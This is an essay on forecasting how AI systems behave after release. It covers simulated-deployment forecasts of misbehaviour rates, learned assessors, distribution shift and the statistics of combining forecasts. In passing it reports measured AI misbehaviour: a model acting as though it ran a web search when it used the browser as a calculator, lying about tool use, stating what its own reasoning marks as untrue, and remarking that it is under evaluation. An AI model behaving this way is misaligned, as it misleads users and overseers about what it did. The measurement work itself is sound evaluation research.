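# Combining forecasts and choosing calibration windows to predict how AI systems behave after deployment

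## The problem of forecasting an AI system's behaviour after deployment

Developers of AI systems try to predict, before a release, what a new system will do once people use it. For example, a company about to release a chat model may have to estimate how many of every 100,000 replies will show a particular fault, such as an invented result from a tool. Its estimate is a behaviour forecast, a number stated in advance for what an AI system will do. The number may be the rate of a kind of misbehaviour, as here, or the success rate on a class of tasks. Chan argued in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024) that responsible decisions about whether and how to deploy a system depend on such predictions. Anyone with access to the system's traffic can check the forecast afterwards.

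OpenAI has tried this on GPT-5.4 Thinking, which it released in March 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by simulated deployment, in which the new model answers conversations that people had held with an older one. They settled the final method some weeks after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the rates in real use. The worst miss for this model was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the rate in use was 35.2. Across the GPT-5 series, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

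Forecasters cannot simply take the rate of a fault from a safety test, because developers fill such tests with hard cases. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of OpenAI's difficult prompts about hate, which came from real conversations in which earlier models had failed. In ordinary use, 39 of 100,000 replies showed the fault, a rate nearly 150 times lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on the current version of this test do not represent average traffic either.

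Forecasters therefore have to convert test scores into rates. As an alternative to their simulation, Williams and colleagues took three earlier GPT-5 models and, for each kind of fault, fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of a model's failure rate on the hard prompts to the logarithm of its failure rate in use. Such a line is a very simple learned predictor, a model fitted to past results of AI systems that outputs behaviour forecasts. (An assessor, which estimates whether a given system will succeed on a given task, is a more elaborate one.) The three pairs of rates are the line's calibration data, the past results that determine its slope and height. Even the crudest method, the persistence forecast, uses one point of calibration data, because it predicts that the next value will equal the last one observed.

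### What changes between calibration and deployment

All these methods apply a number obtained under old conditions to new ones. Distribution shift is the difference between the data behind a predictor and the conditions it must predict. It can arise in the inputs, the system itself or its surroundings, and the remedy depends on the source.

The requests a deployed model receives change with its users, world events, the season and newly connected applications, and a more capable model may attract harder requests. Scores therefore change even when the model stays the same. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models on material from successive years. On later material, the models were less accurate at predicting which works a scientific paper cites and more accurate on questions about the news. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets,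 the older a test result was, the worse it predicted the next period. OpenAI notes on its alignment blog that the ways people use AI have also shifted a great deal in a few years. When Williams and colleagues ran their simulation on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts missed by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent traffic.

The system changes most obviously when a new model replaces the old one. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of lying about tools rose from 65 to 206.8 per 100,000 replies. The simulation, which ran the new model on the old model's conversations, gave 198.2, so nearly all of the rise came from the model rather than the traffic. A change of settings can matter too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that on March 4, 2026 Anthropic lowered the default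 reasoning effort of its coding agent, Claude Code, from high to medium. The model weights stayed the same, but a success rate measured at high effort no longer described what users got by default. This was one of three product changes behind six weeks of complaints.

Surroundings are everything else that shapes the measured result: the tools a model can call, the system prompt (standing instructions the developer puts before each conversation), and the grader, usually another language model, that labels each reply as faulty or not. Another of the three Claude Code changes added a line to the system prompt on April 16 to make the agent less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, the line hurt coding quality, and Anthropic removed it four days later. Anthropic says in its postmortem that neither its internal use nor its evaluations at first reproduced the problems it later identified.

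The forecasting error on calculator hacking also falls under differences in surroundings. To find its cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own traffic, so that both the inputs and the model matched real use. The largest errors remained. They estimate that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, rather than 21, if the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly. They suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the software that serves users, a fault they have since corrected.

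Graders are a harder case, because a new grader can change the measured rate even when the behaviour stays the same. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI raised the number of misalignment categories it tracks in its coding traffic from 6 to 11. OpenAI also warns in the card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, since policies, graders and datasets all change. A forecaster who combines published figures from several years may be fitting a trend in the measurement rather than in the behaviour.

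In practice, traffic and the deployed system change at the same time. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, weekly rates changed more within a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI updated system prompts during those weeks, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of those updates from the effect of changing traffic.

A developer can correct for part of an input shift by reweighting old conversations to match the mix expected after release. Suppose that a fault occurs in 40 of every 100,000 replies that use a search tool and in 5 of every 100,000 that do not. If a fifth of the old conversations used search, the overall rate was 12 per 100,000. If the developer expects two fifths to use search after release, the reweighted rate is 19 per 100,000. Statisticians call this importance weighting, and it works only for differences that somebody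 has recorded. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) divides a shift into an observable part, which shows in a model's numerical representation of the text, and an unobservable part, such as who wrote the text or which details the representation has lost. Standard adjustments correct only the observable part. The paper gives a bound on the error that remains. The bound grows with how strongly the missing variables affect the model's loss and how much they differ between the old and new settings. The analyst cannot learn either quantity from the data, and has to assume them or judge them by comparison with recorded variables.

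### Bias, variance and outcome noise

A forecast can also miss through plain chance. To separate chance from systematic error, imagine the forecaster repeating the whole exercise many times, each time with a fresh draw of calibration data from the same source. The forecast F varies from one repetition to the next, and so does the measured outcome Y. If chance in F is independent of chance in Y, the expected squared error has three parts:

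E[(F − Y)²] = (E[F] − E[Y])² + Var(F) + Var(Y)

Here E is the average over all repetitions and Var is the variance, the average squared distance from that average. The formula comes from writing F − Y as (F − E[F]) + (E[F] − E[Y]) − (Y − E[Y]) and squaring it; the cross terms average to zero. The term (E[F] − E[Y])² is the squared bias, which measures how far the average forecast is from the average outcome. Var(F) is the variance of the forecast, which measures how much the forecast depends on the particular calibration data used. Var(Y) is outcome noise, the part of the outcome that no forecaster could have predicted.

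Suppose a fault's true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, and a method forecasts 6 half the time and 8 the other half. The average forecast is 7, so the bias is −3 and its square is 9. The variance of the forecasts is 1. After release, the developer counts the faults in 100,000 replies. The count will seldom be exactly 10. If the replies are independent, it follows a binomial distribution, whose variance for a rare event is almost equal to its mean of 10. The expected squared error is therefore about 9 + 1 + 10 = 20, and half of it comes from random variation in the count, which is unrelated to the quality of the forecast.

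Using a sample of 700,000 replies, roughly the size of the GPT-5.4 sample, lowers the variance to about 1.4 but leaves the squared bias at 9. Distribution shift adds mainly bias, and more calibration data of the same kind would not reduce it because they come from the same old conditions.

By the same calculation, chance cannot explain the calculator-hacking miss. The measured rate was 35.2 per 100,000 replies and the forecast was 1.7, a gap of 33.5. Over 700,000 replies, the measured rate has a standard deviation of a little over 2 per 100,000. The study drew on about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, which would give the forecast a standard deviation of about 1 per 100,000.

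### Comparing rare rates as ratios

Raw differences are a poor way to compare forecast errors when some faults are a hundred times as common as others. GPT-5.4's measured rates ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 replies, for reasoning in which the model mentions that it is under evaluation, to 322.3, for presenting as true something that its own reasoning marks as untrue. The persistence forecast for this last fault was 267.7, which was nearly 55 too low. For extremist content, the simulation's forecast was 1.3 and the measured rate was 4.6, a difference of 3.3. The first error was over sixteen times as large as the second, yet the first forecast was only 17% too low, while the measured rate of extremist content was three and a half times the forecast.

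Williams and colleagues therefore divide the larger of the two rates by the smaller. Predicting 5 or 20 when the true rate is 10 is then an error of a factor of 2. Taking logarithms of the ratios gives errors that one can add and average. The natural logarithm of 5/10 is −0.69 and that of 20/10 is +0.69. Squared differences in the raw rates would be 25 and 100, which makes the overestimate look four times as bad. They also cap the penalty for underestimating, since a forecast of zero can never miss by more than the true rate. This is a problem for safety work, where underestimates are the more serious error.

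The split into bias, variance and noise also holds when F and Y are logarithms of rates. A bias then corresponds to multiplying the true rate by a constant factor. For example, a method that always forecasts half the true rate has a bias of ln 0.5, or about −0.69, for every fault, common or rare.

Zero has no logarithm, so the usual practice, which Williams and colleagues follow, is to add half a fault to the count K and one reply to the total N, giving a rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1). For 200,000 replies, the rate is then 0.25 per 100,000 with no faults and 0.75 with one. Because a single faulty reply triples the rate, a large ratio between very low rates may mean very little. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

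Averaging forecasts and choosing past data suit rates that a developer can count, but still rarer events call for other methods. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a model may look safe in a small trial but reveal dangerous information over billions of requests. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the behaviour, then extrapolate from the largest of these probabilities to as many as a thousand times more queries. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists many newer techniques for such rare behaviours.

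### Averaging forecasts, or changing the data behind them

Both tools come from statistical forecasting. Forecast combination makes one forecast from several, usually as a weighted average. The benefit is clearest when two forecasts err in opposite directions. For replies in which GPT-5.4 claimed first-hand experience of the physical world, the simulation forecast was 15.4 per 100,000 and the persistence forecast was 49.0. The actual rate after deployment was 34.5. Averaging the logarithms of the two forecasts with equal weight and converting back to a rate gives 27.5. This is off by a factor of 1.26, compared with 2.24 for the simulation and 1.42 for persistence.

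The other tool is to change the calibration window, the stretch of past data used to fit or adjust a predictor. Recent data should reduce bias because it more closely resembles future conditions, but there is less of it, which raises variance. In tests by Thomas and colleagues, a forecast from the latest year alone had an average error about a third smaller than one from the mean of all past years. With monthly data, the error was about a fifth smaller.

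Averaging cannot fully correct forecasts that all err in the same direction, as the forecasts for harassment show. GPT-5.4 produced harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation had predicted 36.5, the line fitted to hard-prompt scores 47.6, and persistence 56.0. All three are too low, so no average with non-negative weights can exceed 56.0. With equal weights on the logarithms, the average is 46.0, which is better than the worst forecast but clearly worse than the best. The shared error is not surprising, because all three forecasts rely on earlier GPT-5 models or on the conversations people had with them. Much of what anyone knows about a new AI system comes from its predecessors. The central questions are whether averaging still helps when forecasts share systematic errors, and how much of the remaining error a better choice of past data can remove.

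## Learned predictors and how they fail on new data

An assessor learns from thousands of recorded successes and failures, whereas Williams and colleagues fitted their line to three data points. It gives a separate forecast for each task. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) traces the idea to a 2022 paper by Hernández-Orallo and others. An assessor is separate from the system it predicts, so outside auditors could build one from test results without access to the system's internals.

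### How to build an assessor

The builder first runs the system on many tasks and has a grader mark each result as a success (1) or a failure (0). The builder then describes each task with a list of numbers, called features. If the assessor will cover several systems, each row of data also includes facts about the system, such as its size. Finally, the builder fits a classifier, which learns how the features relate to the marks. An ordinary classifier is enough. For example, *Beyond the high score* (2025), a study of AI agents that interact in groups, mentions logistic regression and XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

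Logistic regression turns the features x₁ to xₖ into a probability of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

Fitting means choosing the a and weights b₁ to bₖ that make the recorded marks most probable. Suppose there is one feature, a rating from 0 to 5 of how much logical reasoning a task needs, and the fit gives a = 4 and b₁ = −1.2. The probability of success is then 0.83 for a task rated 2 and 0.31 for a task rated 4.

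Averaging these probabilities over the expected tasks gives a behaviour forecast for the system's success rate. If 70% of requests are at level 2 and 30% at level 4, the forecast is 68%. If the mix after release is 40% and 60%, the forecast falls to 52%, so the assessor adjusts for this kind of distribution shift without refitting. As with the omitted variables that Lin and colleagues describe, it cannot adjust for a change that its features don't capture. For example, if the level 4 requests after release involved a software library newer than the system's training data, and the system succeeded on only a tenth of them, the assessor would still predict a success probability of 0.31.

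Researchers score assessors in two main ways. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guesswork. The expected calibration error comes from grouping tasks with similar forecasts and averaging the gap between each group's mean forecast and its actual success rate. (Calibration here means that probabilities match observed frequencies, which is a different matter from the calibration window.)

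Calibration error matters more than AUROC for forecasting the overall success rate after deployment. If an assessor reports half the correct probability of success for every task, its AUROC doesn't change, because the tasks stay in the same order, but its forecast of the overall rate is half what it should be. An assessor that assigns the correct overall rate to every task forecasts that rate perfectly, even though its AUROC is only 0.5. Most published comparisons nevertheless lead with AUROC.

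### What the features can be

Text embeddings are the easiest features to obtain. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. An assessor can use embeddings to learn that a system does badly on questions that resemble, say, tax law problems, but the numbers need not represent what makes those problems hard.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to measure the difficulty itself. They wrote 18 rubrics, each rating a task from 0 to 5 on one kind of demand. Eleven concern abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling what other people believe, and five concern fields of knowledge. The last two are atypicality (how unlike familiar material the task is) and volume (how large the task is). A question with ten easy sums has a high volume but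 needs no more mathematical ability than one sum. A nineteenth feature records how hard the answer is to guess, which matters for multiple-choice questions.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five human raters. People can read such features and see why an assessor expects a failure. The paper has since appeared in *Nature*, according to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's page on the method.

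Other signals come from the system itself. One is token probability, such as the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether its program is correct. Another is agreement between samples, on the theory that a model that can solve a problem will produce similar solutions each time. A third is the hidden state, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. Researchers usually read it with a probe, a logistic regression that uses these numbers as features. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that probes can predict success on mathematics and coding before the model has produced any output. The difficulty they detect is specific to the model, differs from human judgements of difficulty and changes with how the model generates its answers.

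An assessor in the strict sense can use the hidden state at that early point because the system has not yet answered. Measuring agreement between samples requires several complete answers, which one could often just grade instead.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own performance are comparatively unreliable. It also found that a model that had predicted some fields of a dataset well often did badly on another field of the same dataset. Validating on tasks that look closely related to the new one can therefore miss a serious shift.

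### New tasks and new benchmarks

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that researchers were already reporting that assessors did poorly on unfamiliar tasks in 2022, when language models were first used as assessors. In *PredictaBoard* (2025), Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues set up a standard test for this problem. They took the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and trained twelve assessors for each model, one for every pairing of four kinds of text embedding with three classifiers. This gave 492 pairs of model and assessor. They tested the pairs on held-out MMLU-Pro questions and then, for the 38 models with results on both benchmarks, on the difficult reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard.

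Even on MMLU-Pro, most assessors performed close to chance, though a few came near an AUROC of 0.7. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, especially in calibration. Different pairs also did best on the two benchmarks, so a forecaster who chose the best pair on familiar questions would probably have chosen wrongly for the new ones. This is one practical reason to consider averaging forecasts, which doesn't require knowing in advance which one is best.

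Zhou and colleagues trained three kinds of assessor for each of 15 language models. The first two were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. One used the rated demands as features, and the other used text embeddings. The third was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success from the question text. They tested each assessor on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks absent from its training data, and on whole benchmarks absent from its training data. The averages below give more weight to more accurate models.

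| Features | Familiar tasks: AUROC / calibration error | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.747 / 0.037 |
| Text embeddings | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.480 / 0.114 |
| Question text, fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 / 0.043 | 0.788 / 0.075 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

The demand ratings had a higher AUROC than the fine-tuned model only under distribution shift, not on familiar tasks. For GPT-4o, the embedding-based assessor had an AUROC of 0.398 on new benchmarks, so it ranked tasks in the wrong order more often than not. It had probably learned from the embeddings which benchmarks were easy, which is unhelpful or even misleading on a new benchmark. This would also explain why embeddings did much better here on familiar tasks than in PredictaBoard, where all the training questions came from a single benchmark.

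The demand-based assessor also had trouble with the reasoning models. Its AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while its AUROC for GPT-4o fell from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which do not cover all combinations of demands and contain too few very hard questions. They expect broader data to restore the lost accuracy but have not shown that it does.

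These figures are from early 2025, and the systems tested are now old. o1 already answered 84% of the questions correctly, so the shortage of hard questions must be worse for its successors. This matters because an assessor learns little from questions that its system nearly always answers correctly. The ordering of the three methods may well hold for newer systems, but the figures should not be applied to them.

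These calibration errors also don't carry over to rare faults. The smallest in the table, 0.011, equals 1,100 per 100,000, more than three times the rate of the most common fault measured in GPT-5.4's traffic. An assessor for a rare fault would give much lower probabilities and make smaller absolute errors. But it would have very few examples to learn from, because a fault with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice in 16,108 ordinary tasks. Training on hard prompts supplies more examples, but test scores would again have to be converted into rates, which is a problem.

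In the tests so far, the assessor had results from the same system it had to predict. A developer about to release a new model has few or no such results. *Model or Scaffold?* (November 2026) addresses this case for coding agents on a benchmark of 500 tasks. The method first estimates each task's difficulty from other agents' results. It then gives the new agent a short adaptive test, in which the agent's earlier results determine the next task, and predicts the share of all 500 tasks the agent will solve.

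The prediction was off by 3.2 percentage points on average with 25 adaptively chosen tasks, and by 4.8 points with 25 random tasks and the same difficulty estimates. Using only the proportion solved among the 25 random tasks gave an error of 7.0 points, roughly what chance alone would produce with so small a sample. Knowledge of older agents therefore reduced the variance a great deal. However, the tasks were old and their difficulties were known, so the experiment did not test how well the method works when both the agent and the tasks are new.

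### Six predictors of correct code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, November 2026) is the most informative recent test of different signals. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, each wrote ten programs per problem and then gave a one-word verdict on whether each program was correct. Without running the programs, the researchers tried to predict whether each would pass its tests and whether the model's verdict was right.

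The study compared six predictors, including the following four. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its one-word answer, and it needs no training on labeled examples. EigenScore measures how widely the hidden states of several solutions to the same problem are spread. The probe is a logistic regression on the full hidden state. LAT (linear artificial tomography) looks for the direction in the hidden state that best separates passing from failing programs.

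The remaining two predictors use a causal method. The researchers searched for a six-dimensional part of the hidden state that controls the verdict, meaning that copying it from one example into another makes the second example's verdict follow the first's. The value probe is a logistic regression on this part alone. Counterfactual simulation copies this part into 16 other examples and measures how consistently their verdicts change.

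In the test of language shift, each predictor was trained on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and applied to the other two, always on new problems. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting whether a program passes. EigenScore is missing because it scores whole problems instead of single programs.

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder: same language | New language | gpt-oss: same language | New language |
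|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| LAT | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.710 |
| Value probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

The probe was the best predictor in a familiar language but lost most of its lead in a new one. Confidence's performance hardly changed, since it has almost nothing to fit. In a new language, the other three trained predictors kept a lead of about 0.05 over confidence for Qwen3-Coder, but no trained predictor was significantly better than confidence for gpt-oss.

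Predictions of whether the verdict was right suffered more from a change of benchmark. LiveCodeBench has algorithmic puzzles, while BigCodeBench has practical tasks that use software libraries. For gpt-oss, the probe had an AUROC of 0.829 on LiveCodeBench and 0.478 when the researchers applied it to BigCodeBench. Predictions of whether the program would pass declined less. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.656 on BigCodeBench, compared with 0.688 for one trained on BigCodeBench.

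EigenScore, which measures agreement between samples, did no better than chance at identifying the LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-Coder would mostly solve (0.504, against 0.877 for confidence). It needs no labelled examples, so distribution shift did not make it worse, but that is no advantage on a benchmark where it was already at chance.

Campos and colleagues report only rankings, so their results don't show how far off the predicted probabilities would be after a shift. The pass rates suggest the error could be large. In their first evaluation set, 80.4% of gpt-oss's programs passed on LiveCodeBench and 45.8% on BigCodeBench. A forecaster who used the first average for the second benchmark would overestimate the pass rate by almost 35 percentage points, no matter how well they ranked the individual programs.

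### Where the errors are likely to coincide

The six predictors work in very different ways, but they mainly picked up the same thing, which was how often the model failed each problem. This makes them weaker candidates for averaging than their different methods suggest. After a change of language, their AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.81 when Campos and colleagues pooled all the problems, but only between 0.58 and 0.64 when they compared passing and failing programs within a single problem. In the familiar languages, a probe given only the problem, before Qwen3-Coder wrote any code, scored 0.891, slightly more than the 0.886 of a probe also given the program. For gpt-oss the corresponding scores were 0.720 and 0.851, so there the program did add information.

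If every predictor mostly estimates how hard a problem is, a hard problem that looks easy will mislead them all. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 language models whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks. On the factual benchmarks, these self-predictions largely fitted a single scale of difficulty that all the models shared, though some models were more willing than others to say yes.

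On SQuAD, a set of factual questions, the shared scale of expected difficulty correlated at 0.59 with a scale of actual difficulty. The correlation was only 0.23 on questions where the models differed in both their confidence and their results. On those questions, the models' confidence followed surface cues such as length and vocabulary. Because the models share this error, adding a twenty-first model whose confidence follows the same cues would not remove it. The finding is much weaker for the mathematics and science-coding benchmarks, which the statistical model fitted poorly.

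*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result. A predictor trained on the records of many models did as well on other models as on the one it was built from, and it beat predictors that models had learned only for themselves. This is encouraging for predicting a new system from old ones, but it also means that predictors built from different models may provide little independent information.

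Hidden states may be an exception, at least before a shift. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* found that they encode how difficult a question is for that particular model, which is hard to tell from the question alone. This is consistent with Moran and Whiting, whose evidence concerns what models report when asked, because a model's hidden state can contain information that its answer does not.

One can also look for shared errors by listing what each predictor takes in:

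- All of them depend on the text of the task, whether directly or through the model that reads it. If the text leaves out something that matters in deployment, such as a broken tool, none of them can see it beforehand.
- Demand-based assessors depend on one annotator. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the 18 scales to choose small subsets of benchmarks, again with ratings by GPT-4o, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the same collection of 289,944 automatic ratings. If GPT-4o underrates some kind of difficulty, every predictor built on these ratings starts with the same mistake.
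- Trained predictors for one system usually learn from the same past results and the same marks. They share the gaps in those tasks, and they share any errors in the grading. Tests for code, for example, can pass a faulty program.

A system's confidence can be used without past graded results, so gaps and grading errors in the training data affect it much less. Confidence therefore seems better to combine with a demand-based assessor than a second assessor trained on the same results, even if the second assessor scores higher on familiar tasks. This reasoning is based only on the predictors' inputs, and nobody has yet measured how strongly the errors of confidence and a demand-based assessor correlate after the data shifts.

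### Tests of combined assessors

I found no direct test of averaging several assessors under distribution shift. Pacchiardi and colleagues ranked their assessors individually, Zhou and colleagues compared three side by side, and Campos and colleagues compared six in the same way.

The closest evidence is a comparison by Moran and Whiting, which did not involve any shift in the data. For each benchmark, they chose a typical model and asked it 20 times whether it could answer each question. They treated the share of yes replies as the model's forecast of its own success, and compared it with the average of single yes-or-no replies from all the models. The all-model average had the higher AUROC in six of seven cases, and the seventh was practically a tie (0.630 against 0.632). The mean AUROC was 0.68 for the all-model average and 0.62 for the model's own forecast.

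Averaging helped even though the models' judgements had much in common, but it did not help equally everywhere. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, the average reached only 0.532, while a simple classifier that counted features of the question and of one model's reasoning, such as hedging words, reached 0.788. On MMLU-Pro, the classifier scored 0.706 and the average scored 0.630. The average did better in the other five cases. Using different information was therefore sometimes more useful than averaging 20 judgements of the same kind, but Moran and Whiting did not try averaging the classifier's predictions with the models' judgements.

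Random forests provide some indirect evidence about whether averaging helps under distribution shift, since each forest averages many predictors. The embedding-based forest of Zhou and colleagues still fell to an AUROC of 0.480 on new benchmarks. All its trees had learned from the same embeddings of the same tasks, so averaging them could not supply information missing from that data. The demand-based forest, which used the same averaging but better features, stayed at 0.747.

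A direct test would take little work, because Pacchiardi and colleagues have published results for every question and each model has twelve assessors. One could average the twelve forecasts for each BIG-Bench Hard question and compare the result with the assessor that did best on MMLU-Pro. This would be a hard case for averaging, since all twelve assessors learned from the same MMLU-Pro results. A more useful experiment would also include confidence and rated demands.

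## How a weighted average of forecasts reduces error

Whether an average of several assessors' forecasts beats the best individual forecast depends on how large their errors are and how strongly those errors are correlated. In 1963 Barnard averaged two forecasts of monthly airline passenger miles worldwide. One came from a Box-Jenkins model, which uses the correlations between successive months, and the other from exponential smoothing, which gives recent months the most weight. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, reports that the average had a smaller error variance than either forecast.

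Granger (2001) recalled that the obvious next step was to ask whether a weighted average would do better still. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) took two sets of airline passenger forecasts, weighted them by their past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either original. They objected to picking the better forecast and discarding the other, because the discarded one nearly always contains some useful independent information. It may be based on variables that the better forecast does not use, or on a different assumption about how the same variables are related. They warned that a different assumption alone does not guarantee an improvement.

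### The best weight for two forecasts

Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors of two forecasts, each error being the forecast minus the outcome. Assume that both forecasts are unbiased, so that each error averages zero. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the combination is also unbiased, which is why Bates and Granger made the weights add up to one. Its error is we₁ + (1 − w)e₂, and the variance of that error is

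V(w) = w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂ + 2w(1 − w)c

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two error variances and c is their covariance, the average of the product e₁e₂. The covariance is positive when the forecasts tend to miss in the same direction. Dividing it by √(v₁v₂) gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. Setting the slope of V(w) to zero gives the best weight and the variance that goes with it:

w* = (v₂ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

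V* = (v₁v₂ − c²) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

V* can never exceed the variance of the better forecast, because using that forecast alone is one of the available choices. Equal weights carry no such guarantee. Suppose that the first forecast has an error variance of 1 and the second has 2:

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the first forecast | Variance with the best weight | Variance with equal weights |
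|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.60 | 0.84 | 1.39 |

If the errors are uncorrelated, an equally weighted average has a quarter less error variance than the better forecast. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight still reduces the variance slightly, but equal weights do worse than the better forecast alone. In general, equal weights beat the better forecast only if v₂ + 2c is less than 3v₁, which in this example requires a correlation below about 0.35.

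When the correlation between the two forecasts' errors is 0.71, the best weight on the second forecast is zero. This threshold is the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, here 1/√2. Both weights lie between zero and one only while the correlation is below that ratio (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016, *The forecast combination puzzle*). Above it, the best weight on the worse forecast is negative. At a correlation of 0.9, the best combination is the first forecast plus 0.6 times the difference between the two, taken as the first minus the second. The second forecast then mostly exaggerates the errors of the first, so moving away from it is an improvement. The algebra is sound, but few people would trust a negative weight estimated from a handful of outcomes.

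When two forecasts have the same error variance v, the best weight on each is one half, whatever the correlation ρ between their errors. The combined forecast then has error variance v(1 + ρ)/2, so at a correlation of 0.9, averaging removes only 5% of the variance.

### More than two forecasts

Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of work, credit Newbold and Granger with extending the method to any number of forecasts in 1974. The variances and covariances now fill a square table, the covariance matrix Σ, with one row and one column for each forecast. The best weights are

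w* = Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1)

where 1 is a column of ones, and the combined variance is 1/(1′Σ⁻¹1). If the errors are uncorrelated, each weight is proportional to one over that forecast's variance. If they are correlated, the formula also marks down forecasts that resemble each other.

If the errors of three forecasts each have a variance of 1, and the first two have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and 0.2 with the third, the best weights are 0.27, 0.27 and 0.47. The first two forecasts are near-duplicates, so together they get roughly the same weight as the third. The combined error variance is 0.573, and equal weights would raise it to 0.600, an increase of less than 5%. *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (Elliott, 2011) shows that equal weights are optimal when every row of the error covariance matrix Σ has the same sum. This can happen even when the forecasts are not equally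 accurate or equally correlated, so equal weights are optimal or nearly optimal in a wide range of cases.

The general formula is difficult to apply because a forecaster must estimate all of Σ from past errors. For the twelve assessors that Pacchiardi and colleagues trained for each model, Σ contains 78 different variances and covariances.

### Combination as a regression

Granger and Ramanathan (1984), in *Improved methods of combining forecasts*, recast the problem as a regression of past outcomes on past forecasts:

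Y = a + b₁F₁ + b₂F₂ + error

If a is fixed at zero and the two slopes must add up to one, least squares gives Bates and Granger's formula, with v₁, v₂ and c replaced by their averages in past data. Granger and Ramanathan recommended dropping both restrictions. On forecasts of quarterly hog prices, the unrestricted version did better than weights that add up to one, both on the data used for fitting and on other data.

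The constant a removes a steady bias. If two methods both forecast half the true rate of a fault, and there are past outcomes from which to estimate this bias, the regression adds 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, to their combined log forecast. A weighted average with weights adding up to one can't correct this bias, because the average of two identical forecasts is the same forecast.

Letting the slopes, or weights on the forecasts, sum to something other than 1 helps when each forecast covers only part of the relevant information. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which the outcome is the sum of two independent quantities plus noise, and each forecaster knows only one of the quantities. If both quantities and the noise have mean zero and variance 1, each forecast has an error variance of 2, because it misses one quantity and the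 noise. Averaging the forecasts reduces the error variance to 1.5. Adding them, with a slope of 1 on each, reduces it to 1, which is the variance of the noise alone.

Clements describes a related result that Granger published in 1989. In it, several forecasters share some information, and each also has private information. An equal average of J forecasts keeps the common part whole but counts each private part at only 1/J. With five forecasters, if a forecast based on the common information alone is also available, subtracting four times that forecast from five times the average restores the private parts in full. This also multiplies any mistakes in the average by five, so the method suits forecasters who use their information without much error.

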